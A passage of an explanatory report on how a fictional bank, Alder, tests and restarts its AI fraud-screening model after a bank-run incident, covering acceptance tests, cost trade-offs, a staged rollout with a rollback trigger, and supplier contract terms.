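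- On a normal day's payments, the repaired model refers no more than 0.5%.
- On Thursday's 6 million payments, it refers no more than 18,000, which 360 people can review.
- It refers at least 400 of 500 confirmed frauds from the past six months.
- It runs beside the fixed rules for two working days, without affecting any payment, and staff can explain the main differences.

The second and third tests are useful together because engineers could pass the second by teaching the model that large withdrawals are harmless, but the model would then probably fail the third. Engineers should be careful about training the model on Thursday's payments. Victims of a scam may take weeks to report it, so some payments that look genuine in the records will turn out to be fraud. A score of 400 out of 500 means that the true detection rate is plausibly between about 76% and 83%, close enough to the old 80%.

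With payments back at 3 million a day and 600 attempted frauds a day, the rules miss 180 more frauds than the AI would, which costs €360,000 a day. Waiting ten working days for tests would therefore cost €3.6 million. But the rules now refer only 9,000 payments a day, so the usual 300 staff have time to review another 6,000. These can be the payments that the rules cleared but the AI, running in the background, scored as most suspicious. If this catches half of the extra fraud, the cost of waiting falls to €180,000 a day.

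The AI then returns in stages. It screens a tenth of payments for a day, then half for another day, and then all of them. If it refers more than 0.8% of the payments it screens for five minutes at any stage, the duty manager can switch back to the rules without asking anyone. The trigger is a percentage because a model screening only a tenth of payments might never build a queue of 3,000, however badly it performed.

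### If a supplier runs the model

If Alder buys its screening from an outside company, the staff, triggers and deputies can stay the same, but several other parts of the procedure may fail.

The first three fixed rules depend on knowing whom each customer has paid before. If only the supplier holds that history, disconnecting the supplier disables those rules and leaves Alder with only a list of suspect accounts. Alder therefore needs its own copy of the history, updated at least daily. The Financial Stability Board says in its draft that a supplier is easier to replace when a firm can access and move the data. It also suggests that, for high-risk uses, firms plan for an alternative supplier or for providing the service manually. A second supplier would be little help on the Thursday unless Alder had already connected and tested its system, so Alder must be able to rely on the fixed rules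 for the first few days in any case.

Help may also be slow. If the supplier serves 20 banks and several have runs on the same day, they will all be calling the same support desk. Alder's contract could require an answer within 15 minutes, but a penalty for missing that deadline would not shorten the queue. The procedure should therefore work even if the supplier never answers.

The supplier might react to the run by loosening its model for every client at once. That could help Alder, or it could let fraud through without anyone at Alder knowing why referrals had dropped. The draft describes banks that monitor suppliers' release notes and have contracts requiring notice of model changes. Alder should go further and ask for the right to stay on a fixed version of the model during an incident. It should also add a watch trigger for a sudden fall in referrals, for instance below 0.2%.

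Before a restart, Alder has to run the same four tests on a model it cannot see inside. The Reserve Bank of India draft would require a bank to validate a supplier's model independently, whatever certificates the supplier has. To run the tests, Alder needs a test connection for sending the model Thursday's payments and the 500 known frauds, and it has to negotiate that connection when it signs the contract.

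The bank remains responsible for reporting the incident, and the 24 hours start when the bank becomes aware of it. The final report must explain the root cause, and the supplier may be the only one who knows it. Alder's contract therefore gives the supplier ten working days to provide a written explanation, leaving the bank time to question it before the report is due.
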